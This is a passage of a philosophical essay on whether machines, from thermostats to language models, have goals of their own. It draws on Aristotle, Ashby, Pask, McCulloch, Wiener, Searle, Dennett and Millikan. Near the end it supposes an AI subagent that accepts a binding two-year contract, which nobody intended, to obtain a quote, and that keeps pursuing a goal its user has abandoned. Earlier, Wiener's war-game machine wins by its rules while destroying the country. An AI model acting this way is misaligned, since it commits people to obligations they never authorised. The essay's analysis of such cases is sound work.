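Scholars have tried to defend Aristotle's argument in several ways. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, takes him to be assuming, for the sake of argument, that there is an end for which we want everything else. The point about endless chains then shows that we don't want this end for the sake of anything further. The end must also be unique, because if there were two such ends, we would want each for the sake of the other. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* compares our purposes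 to a branching tree with one highest good at the top, but adds that Aristotle allowed for more than one tree. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* reads the passage as advice that people do better to organise their lives around a final end, not as an attempt to prove that they must already have one.

None of these readings gives us a reason to expect a machine to have a single top-level purpose. In Powers's hierarchy, several higher systems share the same lower ones, and the design doesn't require a single system above them all. The office could have one controller for comfort and another for saving fuel, with neither goal serving a further goal in the machine.

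Aristotle also considered only chains that stop and chains that go on forever. A chain of purposes could instead return to where it began.

### A goal that is built in

The chain can end most simply in a goal that the machine starts out with. In his 1988 outline for the American Society for Cybernetics, Powers set aside the question of what sits at the top of the hierarchy, saying only that the answers were obvious. But he described reference values that no higher loop sends. He called them intrinsic reference signals and said they came from DNA, "for lack of a better idea".

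These signals specify things like blood sugar level, body temperature and carbon dioxide concentration. Powers thought they could not include an instruction as general as "survive", because they have to work from the beginning of life, before the brain is organised enough to understand it. He allowed that some might be more elaborate, such as a limit on the total error in the brain.

A separate reorganising system compares the intrinsic signals with the body's actual state. If they differ, it makes random changes to the connections in the hierarchy of loops, and it makes them faster when the error is larger. It stops when the error disappears, which leaves the latest connections in place. The intrinsic signals therefore affect the hierarchy without passing numbers down to it. Powers compared this to opening an unmarked door. A person who doesn't know whether to push or pull tries one, then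 the other if the door stays shut.

Powers credited much of this idea to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an organism must keep within certain limits to live. In the late 1940s he built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units, each with a moving needle. When a needle strayed too far, a switch kept changing that unit's connections at random until the needles settled. Powers gave each variable a single target value instead of Ashby's upper and lower limits, and he hoped experiments might settle which was right.

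Suppose an engineer adds a device of this kind to the office. It can wire the controllers in four ways, only one of which works, and it picks one at random after every hour in which the room feels colder than 18 degrees or warmer than 24. It will need four picks on average to find the right wiring, with a 10 per cent chance of needing more than eight.

Trial and error takes too long if too many things have to be right at once. If the device has ten sets of four wirings, and every set has to be correct before the room improves at all, the average search would take about 120 years. If the device could test each set separately, it would need about 40 hours. A few built-in goals can therefore organise a large hierarchy by trial and error only if parts of the hierarchy can succeed on their own.

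Once the device has found a wiring that works, the supervisor and thermostat have reference values and act on them as before. So the lower levels still have real goals when the goal above them is built in. The limits of 18 and 24 came from the engineer, just as the limits for blood sugar are usually attributed to natural selection. But the device doesn't need anything above it while it is running.

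### A goal from outside the machine

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, denied that any machine can reorganise itself, although the homeostat appears to. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes the sense of "self-organizing" he had in mind: "changing from a bad way of behaving to a good".

His argument depends on what he meant by organisation. At any moment a machine is in some state, and a rule determines which state comes next:

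next state = f(present state).

The machine's organisation is the rule f that it follows. Suppose the machine seems to change its organisation from f to a different rule, g. Something must have determined when the change happened. If that something is part of the machine, it belongs in the description of the machine's state, and f was never the complete rule. The complete rule covers the behaviour before and after the change, and it has stayed the same. If that something is outside the machine, the machine did not reorganise itself.

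At noon the thermostat follows the rule "run the boiler below 21 degrees", and at one o'clock "run the boiler below 22", because the supervisor, a controller outside the thermostat, has changed the rule. If we draw the boundary around both controllers, the position of the dial becomes part of the machine's state. The complete rule, which is the same at noon and at one, is then to run the boiler whenever the air is colder than the dial setting, and to move the dial whenever the room feels warmer or colder than the manager's figure.

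Ashby concluded that a machine can appear to organise itself only if it is coupled to another machine. The first machine is then self-organising as part of the larger whole. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's paper, writes that the homeostat's upper level made random changes that reorganised the lower level, and that the machine had no innate tendency to change by itself.

Fifteen years earlier, in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) had argued, against a widespread belief, that a machine could be fully determinate and still change its own organisation spontaneously. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because a part that switches the connections can count as inside the machine for one purpose and outside it for another.

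The 1962 argument is sound, but it is largely about how to describe a machine. It shows that a machine with a fixed boundary has one complete rule that never changes unless something outside intervenes. That rule may still include a goal, as the supervisor's includes the manager's figure, and one part may still change the goal of another. The argument also doesn't require an endless series of machines. The supervisor needs the manager to supply a new figure, but can keep pursuing the old one without the manager. So even if the highest goal comes from outside, the lower levels have real goals too, as long as some level stores what it receives.

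### A goal left open

Sometimes the person at the top doesn't know the exact goal. In a 1969 essay on architecture, Pask wrote that the goal of a designed system is nearly always underspecified. He thought an architect knows the purpose of a responsive building no better than that of an ordinary house, and can only set constraints within which the building may develop in desirable ways.

The office manager might ask for comfort without naming a temperature. Suppose nine people work in the office, and their preferred temperatures run from 19 to 23 degrees in steps of half a degree. Each hour, everyone who feels too cold presses a button that raises the target by 0.1 degrees, and everyone who feels too warm presses one that lowers it by 0.1. The target will settle close to 21, where four people press each button and one is content. If the "too cold" button raises the target by 0.2 degrees instead,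 the target will settle between 21.5 and 22, where six people feel too warm and three too cold.

Nobody gave the supervisor either figure. The people supplied the preferences, and whoever chose the step size decided, perhaps without thinking about it, how much a complaint about cold should count. The supervisor still has a definite target at every moment, and so does the thermostat. If the manager had provided no buttons and no other way of arriving at a number, the supervisor would have no goal. An open goal therefore gives the lower levels real goals only if something supplies what it leaves unspecified.

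This may seem to turn the open goal back into a built-in one, since the rule about the buttons is now at the top. An engineer could make that rule adjustable too, but would then need another rule for adjusting it. Pask warned of this kind of indefinite regress. An observer explaining how a controller got its goal can model a second controller that sets it, but the second controller also has a goal, so the observer needs a third. The machine has only as many controllers as the engineer installed, so the regress is in the observer's explanation. Pask thought that, with some systems, an observer could do better by asking about the goal or agreeing on a new one in conversation.

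In *The Phenomenon of Science*, the physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin argues that the highest level of control keeps changing, because each new stage of evolution adds a controller above the previous highest one. The book's chapter *On the Path Toward the Human Being* begins with cells that move at random. Irritability, the ability to react to the surroundings, then brings movement under control. Networks of nerves bring irritability under control, and learning brings reflexes under control.

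Turchin writes that an animal's highest controller is a criterion of satisfaction that changes the animal's goals but doesn't change itself. Through culture, people gain control of even this criterion, because they discover that upbringing and reflection can alter what satisfies them. They then have to ask what they should want, and he thinks they can't work out the answer, because "a goal can only be deduced from a goal". People who are free to choose what they want are also free to choose what they want to want, which leaves their whole system of behaviour "suspended in the air".

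Turchin's solution was an act of will. He chose to contribute to the evolution of the universe, but he accepted that no knowledge or logic could force anyone else to do the same. His description of the problem seems exaggerated, though. He also says that the satisfactions of basic physical needs hardly change as culture develops, so people would still want food even if they didn't know the meaning of life.

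### Goals in a circle

The regress argument assumes that one level is the highest. In 1945 the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a nervous system with no highest level in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*. He thought purposeful activity depended on closed circuits, each with its own goal. When an animal can't do two things at once, the circuit for one has to inhibit the circuit for the other, and the animal's choice shows which circuit dominates.

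He began with what a hierarchy of values would require. One end must be preferable to all the others, and another must be the least preferable. An animal that prefers one end to a second, and the second to a third, must also prefer the first to the third. This means that all values are amounts of one kind of thing, like weights or prices.

Suppose that circuits A, B and C produce three incompatible acts. A inhibits B, and B inhibits C. If A also inhibits C, the result is a hierarchy with A at the top. If C inhibits A instead, the animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. McCulloch called this arrangement a heterarchy.

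No scale of value fits these choices. If we write v for the value of an act, the first two preferences mean that v(A) > v(B) and v(B) > v(C), so v(A) > v(C). But the third preference means that v(C) > v(A). The animal would make the same three choices every time, so it isn't choosing carelessly.

McCulloch wrote that six neurons are enough for such a system. He didn't explain the number, but presumably each of the three circuits needs two cells to form a loop, with branches between the loops to inhibit them. He noted that a hierarchy's wiring can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines, while a heterarchy's needs one crossing or a doughnut-shaped surface. An animal with these six cells has no *summum bonum*, or highest good, because each of its three ends gives way to one of the others.

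McCulloch's 1952 lecture *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* gave some evidence that this happens. He had found circular preferences when he asked people to compare rectangles divided in different ways. He also said that a hundred male rats deprived of food and sex would all prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. He named no source for the claim about rats, so it is weak evidence. The rats' choices could also fit a single scale of value if the threat of a shock changed how much they valued food, because the conditions would then differ from one choice to the next.

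McCulloch saw no reason to expect a hierarchy to have greater survival value than a heterarchy. Economists have usually been less tolerant of circular preferences. Someone who would pay a penny to exchange B for A, another to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B could end up with B again, three pennies poorer. Circular preferences are therefore a disadvantage, but only to someone who receives such a series of offers.

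McCulloch's choices are always between two acts, and it is less obvious what the animal would do if all three were available. A very simple model, in which each circuit is active whenever the circuit that inhibits it was silent a moment earlier, never settles. While A is active it silences B, which allows C to start, and C then silences A. With A silent, B starts and silences C, which allows A to start again. A real animal might get stuck on one act because of differences in timing or strength, but the pattern of dominance doesn't determine which act that would be.

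A group can have a circular preference even if none of its members does. In McCulloch's example, three people vote to choose one of themselves. Each ranks themselves first, the neighbour on their right second, and the neighbour on their left third. Suppose Ben sits on Ann's right and Carl on Ben's. Ann then beats Ben with Carl's vote, Ben beats Carl with Ann's, and Carl beats Ann with Ben's. If the office had three owners with preferences like these about the heating, the manager's instructions would depend on which two options they voted on.

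In *A Note on A Heterarchy of Values*, Arbib points out that the dictionary defines "heterarchy" as the rule of an alien. McCulloch's sense of the word still became established in cybernetics and spread to early artificial intelligence, where Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert stressed the importance of heterarchical control in solving problems.

A, B and C each have a real goal even though they form a circle, because each circuit has its goal before any of them inhibits another. The circle determines only which goal the animal pursues at a given moment.

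It would be different if the levels in a circle *set* one another's goals. Three thermostats in separate rooms could each copy the setting of the next, with the third copying the first. If they start at 19, 21 and 23 degrees and all copy at once, the three numbers travel around the circle forever. If each instead moves halfway towards its neighbour's setting at every step, they all approach 21. At any moment each thermostat has a definite setting and works towards it, so each has a goal in Pask's strict sense. But tracing the settings around the circle reveals no reason for a room to be at 21 degrees, only the settings the thermostats happened to start with.

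### Desires about desires

Philosophers who study the will have argued about a similar regress. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other creatures in having a certain kind of desire about their desires. A drug addict may want to take the drug and also want not to act on that desire. If he acts on it anyway, Frankfurt said, he acts against his own will, although he is doing something he wants to do. Frankfurt called an addict who has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on a wanton.

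But the higher desire is also only a desire, and the addict might have a third-level desire to stop being so hard on himself. Frankfurt saw that the series had no obvious limit. He answered that someone who identifies decisively with one of his desires has settled the matter at every higher level as well.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that adding levels does not give a desire authority. If two desires conflict, a desire about them is just one more competitor. Someone could be as indifferent to his higher desires as a wanton is to his lower ones, and calling a commitment decisive doesn't explain why it counts as the person's own. Watson thought the authority came instead from the person's judgments about what is worth doing, such as an addict's judgment that the drug is bad for him, which is not a stronger or higher craving.

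Frankfurt replied in 1987 with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum could always check it again, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop if she is confident that she would get the same answer. In 1992 he added that people identify with a desire if they are satisfied with it, meaning they have no active interest in changing it. Satisfaction doesn't require another desire at a higher level, so the series can end.

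This explains how the series of desires can stop, but it is less clear that it answers Watson. A person might be satisfied with a desire because he is exhausted, or because somebody has manipulated him. Frankfurt required the satisfaction to come from the person's own understanding of his condition, which helps with exhaustion but less with manipulation, since a clever manipulator could influence that understanding too.

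The comparison with machines is imperfect, because the supervisor's output fixes the thermostat's setting, whereas the addict's higher desire may have no effect on the lower one. But in both cases the lower level's goal doesn't depend on the higher level's authority. The addict wants the drug even if he also wants not to want it, and whether or not that higher desire has any special claim to represent him. The thermostat's goal is 22 degrees whether or not anything above the supervisor justifies that figure.

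Watson's objection also applies to any attempt to give the heating system a purpose by adding layers. An engineer could install a third controller that sets the supervisor's target according to the season and the price of gas. The supervisor's goal would then come from inside the machine, but nothing in the machine would have set the new controller's goal. Someone who doubted that the original system had a purpose would have no more reason to think the new one does.

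## Are a machine's purposes its own or its makers'?

The office thermostat has a goal as long as its mechanism holds a reference value and acts on it, whether the supervisor, the manager or an accidental knock of the dial set that value. Many philosophers accept this but deny that the goal belongs to the thermostat. On their view, the people who build and use a machine supply its purpose, and the purpose remains theirs.

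### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version of this view in a 1953 critique of cybernetics. He thought Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had confused serving a purpose with having one. The target-seeking torpedo in their example serves the purpose of the sailors who launch it, and that purpose would be just as much the sailors' if the torpedo couldn't steer.

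Jonas argued that an animal hunting its prey and the torpedo both sense a target and use what they sense to guide their movement, but only the animal wants something. He called this wanting "emotion", using the word broadly enough to include hunger and fear, and traced it to metabolism. Unlike the torpedo, an animal has needs because it must keep replacing the material of its own body, so things can go well or badly for it.

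Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, draws a similar line between organisms, which act for their own ends, and machines, which act for the ends of a maker or user. He asks who benefits from what each part does. In an example he takes from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, and the elephant's good serves no further end. The pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant to help the air conditioner work, which benefits the person who bought it. Nicholson concludes that a machine as a whole has a function, while an organism as a whole does not.

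Jonas allows an exception for the animals and plants that people keep. A farmer who keeps a cow for milk gives her a function that she wouldn't have in the wild. Farmers bred her for milk, but she still wants grass, so a purpose that comes from people can coexist with the animal's own. Evidence that a machine serves somebody therefore doesn't show that it has no purposes of its own. To reach that conclusion, Jonas needs his other premise, that machines have no needs.

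The premise is true of the thermostat, for which a cold room is no worse than a warm one. Whether the thermostat therefore lacks purposes of its own depends on what we mean by "own". For Barandiaran and Rama, as for Jonas, a system has its own purposes only if something is at stake for it, so the thermostat has none. But if we are only asking which object in the building steers the air towards 21 degrees, it is the thermostat.

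### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, one of the three authors Jonas had criticised, came to worry more about what machines do with the purposes people give them. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He thought this belief led people to assume they could always step in and correct a machine they had made.

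Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up things like pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would have fitted best with winning, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy at finishing a game, because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

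Wiener expected machines to go further. A chess player thinks at several levels: tactics, strategy, what should have shaped the strategy, and how much of the past is still a guide. A machine that revises its own policy has reached the second level, strategy. Wiener saw no definite limit to how many more levels it might reach, though he thought the brain would stay ahead at some level for a long time.

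Wiener thought the danger lay mostly in speed. Suppose an owner programs a bottle factory to maximize output. He may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A switch that stops the factory doesn't help an owner who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared this owner to a patient whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense where his legs are. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could choose a strategy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

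People supplied every purpose in these examples. The factory pursues high production because its owner asked for it. Wiener warned people to make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". In Pask's terms, the purpose in a machine can be exactly the one somebody gave it and still differ from the purpose for the machine.

Arthur Samuel, the engineer who had written IBM's checkers program, published a reply in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will. Its apparent intentions, he wrote, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He allowed that a program might change its subsidiary intentions, then the rules for deriving them, then the way it changes those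 rules, and even that a machine might design a better machine. But he argued that a machine can't take any of these steps until someone has instructed it how to proceed.

This reasoning explains well where a machine's goals come from, but it is less convincing about whose they are. Suppose a programmer plays against his own checkers program and loses. During the game he is trying to win, while the program is choosing moves that lead to his defeat. He gave the program that goal months earlier, but it would be odd to say that the intention behind each move against him is his.

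Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later attitude to automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's earlier view, which he thought was still true, that the danger from machines came from our own stupidity in material form and not from any independent will. But Wiener could still have agreed with that in 1960, since the owner in his bottle example was the stupid one. They disagreed much less about where a machine's purposes come from than about whether knowing this makes the machine safe to leave running. Wiener seems to have been right on the second question, which Samuel's reply doesn't address.

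Surprising behaviour doesn't settle whether a machine's purposes are its own, either. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) describes a program that buys shares in the best company it can find. If two tie, the program can ask its user or choose for itself, perhaps using a random number. If that number comes from a device that splits a beam of light and records which way a single photon goes, nobody can predict the purchase. The program still has no preference between the companies, and its choice is unpredictable because people lack information about the photon.

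Johnson and Verdicchio use a modest definition of autonomy, in which a machine is more autonomous if it determines its course of action while running, based on the conditions around it and without human intervention. A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor is more autonomous than one with a timer, because the owner no longer has to switch it off after rain. In both cases, people set the goal of watering the garden.

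### Borrowed meaning

The American philosopher John Searle gave a different reason for thinking that a machine's purposes are not its own. In 1980 he imagined sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules, and he passes back symbols that they read as sensible answers. He doesn't understand any of the Chinese. A computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so he concluded that running a program can't be enough to understand anything, and that the symbols have meaning only for the people outside.

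Searle later contrasted three remarks about thirst. Someone who says "I am thirsty" reports a real state directed at drinking. The French sentence with the same meaning is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Someone who says the lawn is thirsty is speaking loosely, since the lawn only behaves as if it wanted water. For Searle, a computer's states are like the French sentence or the lawn, and never like the thirsty person.

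The philosopher Saul Kripke similarly argued that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do. When a broken tooth makes the old adding machine show 11 for 7 plus 5, the wheels still follow the laws of mechanics, and we call the result wrong because someone wanted the machine to add.

*Machine Intentions* examines the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that machines are not original agents, meaning agents that don't owe their agency to another. She argues that an original agent must be able to form intentions, and that this requires a first-person perspective, which is roughly the ability to think of itself as itself and not merely as something that fits a description. She holds that machines lack this perspective. Baker wanted the stronger conclusion that computers *can't* act, but *Machine Intentions* notes that this requires a stronger premise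 about what machines could ever have. It is hard to see how examining existing machines could support such a premise.

### A coin tester in Panama

In the 1980s, Dennett replied to Searle and others with two imaginary machines. One was a device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and rejects nearly everything else, though some worthless metal discs also get through. Nothing in the physics of the device makes a quarter the right coin and a disc the wrong one. Accepting a disc is a mistake only because the makers and owners wanted the device to detect quarters.

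Now somebody ships the device to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, the American mints that struck Panama's quarter-balboas used the same metal stock as for US quarters, so a vending machine can't tell the coins apart. The device's inner workings haven't changed, and it goes into the same physical state as before when it accepts a quarter-balboa, but in Panama that is a correct detection and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

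Dennett asked when the change takes place. If a Panamanian drinks company chose the device because it could detect balboas, he thought the first balboa it accepts counts as a success. If the device arrived by accident, in his view its first acceptance means nothing, and it starts to detect balboas only when someone notices that it is useful and puts it to work. A counter that still carries the total from the device's years in America makes no difference.

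The office thermostat has a similar history, since an engineer designed it for greenhouses and it now serves office workers. Dennett's opponents agreed with him about such devices. The philosopher Jerry Fodor told him that coin testers were irrelevant because everyone knew that artefacts have only derived intentionality. They thought people were different. Suppose a man travels to another planet and sees an animal that looks like a horse but belongs to another species. Fodor and Searle would say there is a fact about whether he believes he is seeing a horse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought the man and the coin tester were in the same position, and that in some cases there is no fact to discover.

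### A robot with a passenger

Dennett's other machine was much more capable. In his thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule. You could build a fixed station in a place with plenty of sunlight and water, but someone might put a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule, looks for energy and stays out of danger.

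You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots or form alliances with them. It will set subsidiary goals based on its situation, including projects that may last a century, and some of these will be foolish. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you and serve some other cause.

On the view that artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot only behaves as if it were planning and persuading, because it exists to protect you. Dennett pointed out that human beings are in the same position. He borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that bodies are survival machines for genes. We exist because our ancestors' bodies helped their genes to survive, though we can ignore this and devote our lives to something else. So if what the robot was built to do makes its goals merely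 derived, ours must be derived too.

Genes can't intend anything, and Dennett credited the designing to natural selection instead. Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it still tracks reasons, in the sense that hearts spread because they pump blood and not because of the sound they make. Dennett concluded that if anything has original intentionality, it is this process. He held that human intentionality is real but as derived as a robot's, and that a shopping list in the head has no more built-in meaning than one on paper. His chain of derivation therefore ends at a process that intends nothing, whereas Samuel's ends at a programmer with a will.

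Some writers would reject the comparison. Von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* puts the instrumental purposes of devices in a different domain from the purposes that metaphysicians have attributed to nature. *Levels of Representationality* notes that Dennett's test of useful prediction applies equally to lawnmowers, chess programs and people, which makes it hard to say what a person has that a lawnmower doesn't.

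### Where Searle and Dennett part

Searle answered that natural selection has only as-if intentionality, like a lawn we describe as thirsty. Speakers can give a sentence meaning because they mean something by it, but natural selection means nothing by what it produces, so it has no meaning to pass on. Evolution explains why people have brains that produce thoughts, just as it explains why they have livers that produce bile, but for Searle, explaining where an ability came from does not show that the thoughts' meaning is borrowed. He also denied that selection gives organs real functions. The heart causes blood to circulate, but in his view this is its function only relative to people who value survival.

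Searle seems to be right about the word "derived". A thing can derive a purpose only from something that has one, and Dennett stretched the word to cover any purpose with an outside source. But this still doesn't show that being made by someone makes a machine's purposes derived.

Neither Dennett nor Searle would accept that having makers is what makes a robot's goals borrowed. Suppose that a robot exactly like the sleeper's arose on a distant planet, through millions of years of blind variation and selection among simpler machines. On that view, the robot on earth would have only its makers' goals while its double had goals of its own, although nobody could tell the two apart by inspecting them. Dennett would say that both robots have the same kind of intentionality as we do. Searle would say that neither has any of its own, because both merely run programs. He accepted that a man-made machine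 could think, as long as it had the same causal powers as a brain.

So Dennett's robot damages Samuel's argument more than Searle's. Samuel inferred that the intentions were the programmer's because a programmer existed. He also wrote that the only alternatives to this view were to believe in magic or to believe that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's, and Dennett accepts something close to the second. Searle's argument depends on what happens inside the machine, so the history of its construction is irrelevant. But Searle never specified which causal powers of the brain matter, so we can't check whether a given machine has them.

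Dennett and Searle also disagreed about how definite a meaning has to be. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say that its eye wrongly signalled a fly, or that it correctly signalled a small dark moving thing and the mistake came later. Dennett thought biologists can recommend one description as more useful but can't find a further fact that makes it true. Searle would accept this for a thermostat, whose goal could be a temperature or only a certain voltage in its sensor's wire, but not for a person thinking about a glass of water. Each of us feels quite sure about what we mean, but it is still unsettled whether that feeling is evidence that our meanings are definite, as Searle believed, or only another thing for biologists to explain.

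### Functions that pass from one thing to another

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory allows a purpose to be both derived and the machine's own. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she defined a thing's "proper function" by its history. In the simplest case, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped produce more animals with hearts. A heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it.

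She then allowed functions to pass from a producer to its products. A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism whose function is to match the colour of whatever the animal sits on. If the chameleon sits on a carpet of a colour that no chameleon has ever met, its skin takes on a new pattern. That pattern has the function of matching the carpet, even though it has no history of its own. Its function derives from that of the mechanism that produced it but still belongs to the pattern, so if the match is poor, the pattern itself is wrong.

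In the same way we can follow the function of the office thermostat from natural selection to a reading on its dial:

1. Some of our ancestors had brains that formed intentions and helped to carry them out. This often got them what they needed, and they left more descendants as a result. The mechanism that forms intentions therefore has the function of producing intentions that lead to their own fulfilment.
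2. An engineer forms the intention that a device should hold air at whatever temperature its dial shows. Nobody's ancestors had this intention, but it comes from the same mechanism, so its function is to bring such a device about and have it work.
3. She builds the thermostat in order to carry out her intention. The thermostat thereby has the function of holding the air at the dial's temperature, and keeps it after she has retired and forgotten the job.
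4. The wall turns cold, and the supervisor, which has a function of its own from its programmer, moves the dial to 22.72 degrees. That setting has the function of making the room feel right today, although no human being ever thought of the figure.

If the thermostat sells well and the factory copies it because it works, the later thermostats also have this function in the simplest way, as hearts do. The two sources can give the same thermostat different functions. If a buyer orders one as a prop for a play, it has one function from the thermostats it was copied from and another from the buyer.

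Millikan's view explains why a machine's purpose can outlast the people who gave it, and why a broken machine still has one. But a thermostat can have a function of its own without having a stake in anything, so the view would not satisfy Jonas. Nor does having a proper function require having a purpose in Pask's strict sense, since a tea strainer has a proper function but holds no reference value.

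Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and by chance creates a perfect duplicate of the thermostat. The duplicate would hold a room at 21 degrees as well as the original, but because it has no ancestors and no maker, by Millikan's definition it has no function and can't malfunction. Many people find this hard to accept, though Millikan accepted this sort of result. The duplicate still has a goal, because its mechanism represents one and pursues it. A thing's history therefore seems to determine what it is supposed to do, but not what it is now trying to do.

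### Language models

Large language models have revived the dispute, because people talk with them much as they do with one another. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), defend the view that the most sophisticated models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They begin with things the models plainly seem to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. Answering a question takes knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and acting on a suggestion involves wanting and intending, so they argue that anything with the first few abilities has the rest of a mind too. They reject the objection that the models lack intrinsic intentionality. Searle would probably have rejected their first step, saying that a model answers questions only in the sense in which the coin tester recognises quarters.

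*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023, revised 2025), argues for a narrower claim, that a language model's internal states can be about the world without relying on the meanings that human readers supply. On their view, a state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can meet both conditions, since training keeps whatever internal arrangements improve the results. This is close to Millikan's account, with training in place of evolution. If it is correct, a model's states can be about coffee or Panama in their own right. That would still leave open whether the model has any aims, since a state can represent something without being directed at any result.

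Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, goes further and writes that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, can develop their own goals, independently of a programmer or coach. He starts from Polanyi's account of bodily skill, in which a person relies on many half-noticed clues to attend to the single thing they add up to, and can't fully list the clues afterwards. Neural networks also combine many inputs into one result, through intermediate steps that programmers can't easily interpret. Lowney compares a network in training to a martial artist who learns to put the power of the hips into a punch after months of failed attempts. He suggests modelling how networks develop goals with attractors, the states that a system tends to settle into.

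The parallel with skill is persuasive, but the claim about goals needs more support. Lowney himself says that the main training procedure, which adjusts a network's connection strengths to reduce its errors, makes corrections towards given ends. A learner can find their own way to throw a punch without having chosen to learn karate. And a state that a system settles into isn't necessarily its goal.

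Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that a language model is not an autonomous agent, because it is not the product of its own activity and doesn't generate its own norms or goals. They liken it to a library that talks. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. Seth is writing about experience, not purpose, but Searle held that only a being capable of conscious states can have intentionality of its own. Anyone who agrees with both must deny that present models have purposes of their own.

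These writers mostly agree about how the models work. Those who count a model's aims as its own usually ask what the model represents and does, while those who deny this usually ask whether anything matters to it. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, so the writers disagree partly about which test decides whether an aim is the model's own.

### Source, holder and responsibility

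Samuel's reply treated three questions as one: where a goal came from, what is pursuing it now, and who is responsible for the result. These can have different answers, as they do in the cases below.

| Case | Where the goal came from | What pursues it now | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat still holds 22.72 degrees after someone cuts its wire | The supervisor, and the manager who set it | The thermostat | The manager, or whoever cut the wire |
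| A factory makes bottles that nobody will buy | The owner | The factory's control system | The owner |
| A frightened dog bites a postman | The dog's own fear | The dog | In most places, the dog's owner |
| A delivery driver speeds in order to get home early | The driver | The driver | The driver, and often the employer as well |

The dog has needs, so even Jonas would say that its purpose is its own, but we hold its owner responsible for the damage it does. An owner can therefore be responsible for a goal that the owner neither had nor supplied. So a developer can't escape responsibility by showing that a machine's goals are its own, and we can hold the developer responsible without proving that the goals are really the developer's.

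Suppose an office manager asks an AI research system to find a way to lower the gas bill before winter. Its lead agent instructs one subagent to read last year's bills, a second to compare suppliers, and a third to get a firm quote from the cheapest supplier by five o'clock. The supplier's website gives firm quotes only to customers who accept its terms, so the third subagent accepts them. The terms commit the office to buying gas from that supplier for two years.

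The goal of getting a quotation by five came from the lead agent's instructions, which came from the manager's request and from whatever the developers' training had taught the lead agent about dividing up a task. The step of accepting the terms came from the subagent's own planning. Samuel would call it a subsidiary intention, and the contract would certainly not exist without the manager's request, but the manager never intended a contract. The contract resembles the unwanted bottles, except that the request passed through two more intermediaries.

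While the work is going on, it is the subagent that pursues the quotation, trying another page if one fails to load. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that it is legitimate to ascribe intentions or wants to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. From "It wants a quotation by five", we can infer that the subagent will keep looking for ways round obstacles, as a clerk would, but not that it will be disappointed if it fails, so the description passes McCarthy's test only in part.

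Now suppose that the manager changes her mind and decides to stay with the present supplier, but the message doesn't reach the subagent. It keeps trying to get a quotation that no person in the building wants any more. This is awkward for the view that the goal was only ever the manager's. A follower of Searle could reply that a shop's "Closed" sign keeps its derived meaning after the shopkeeper dies. That is true, but the sign takes no action to keep the shop closed, whereas the subagent is still working to get the quotation. For practical purposes we need to be able to say that the goal is now the subagent's, at least in the sense that we must stop the subagent to stop the pursuit.

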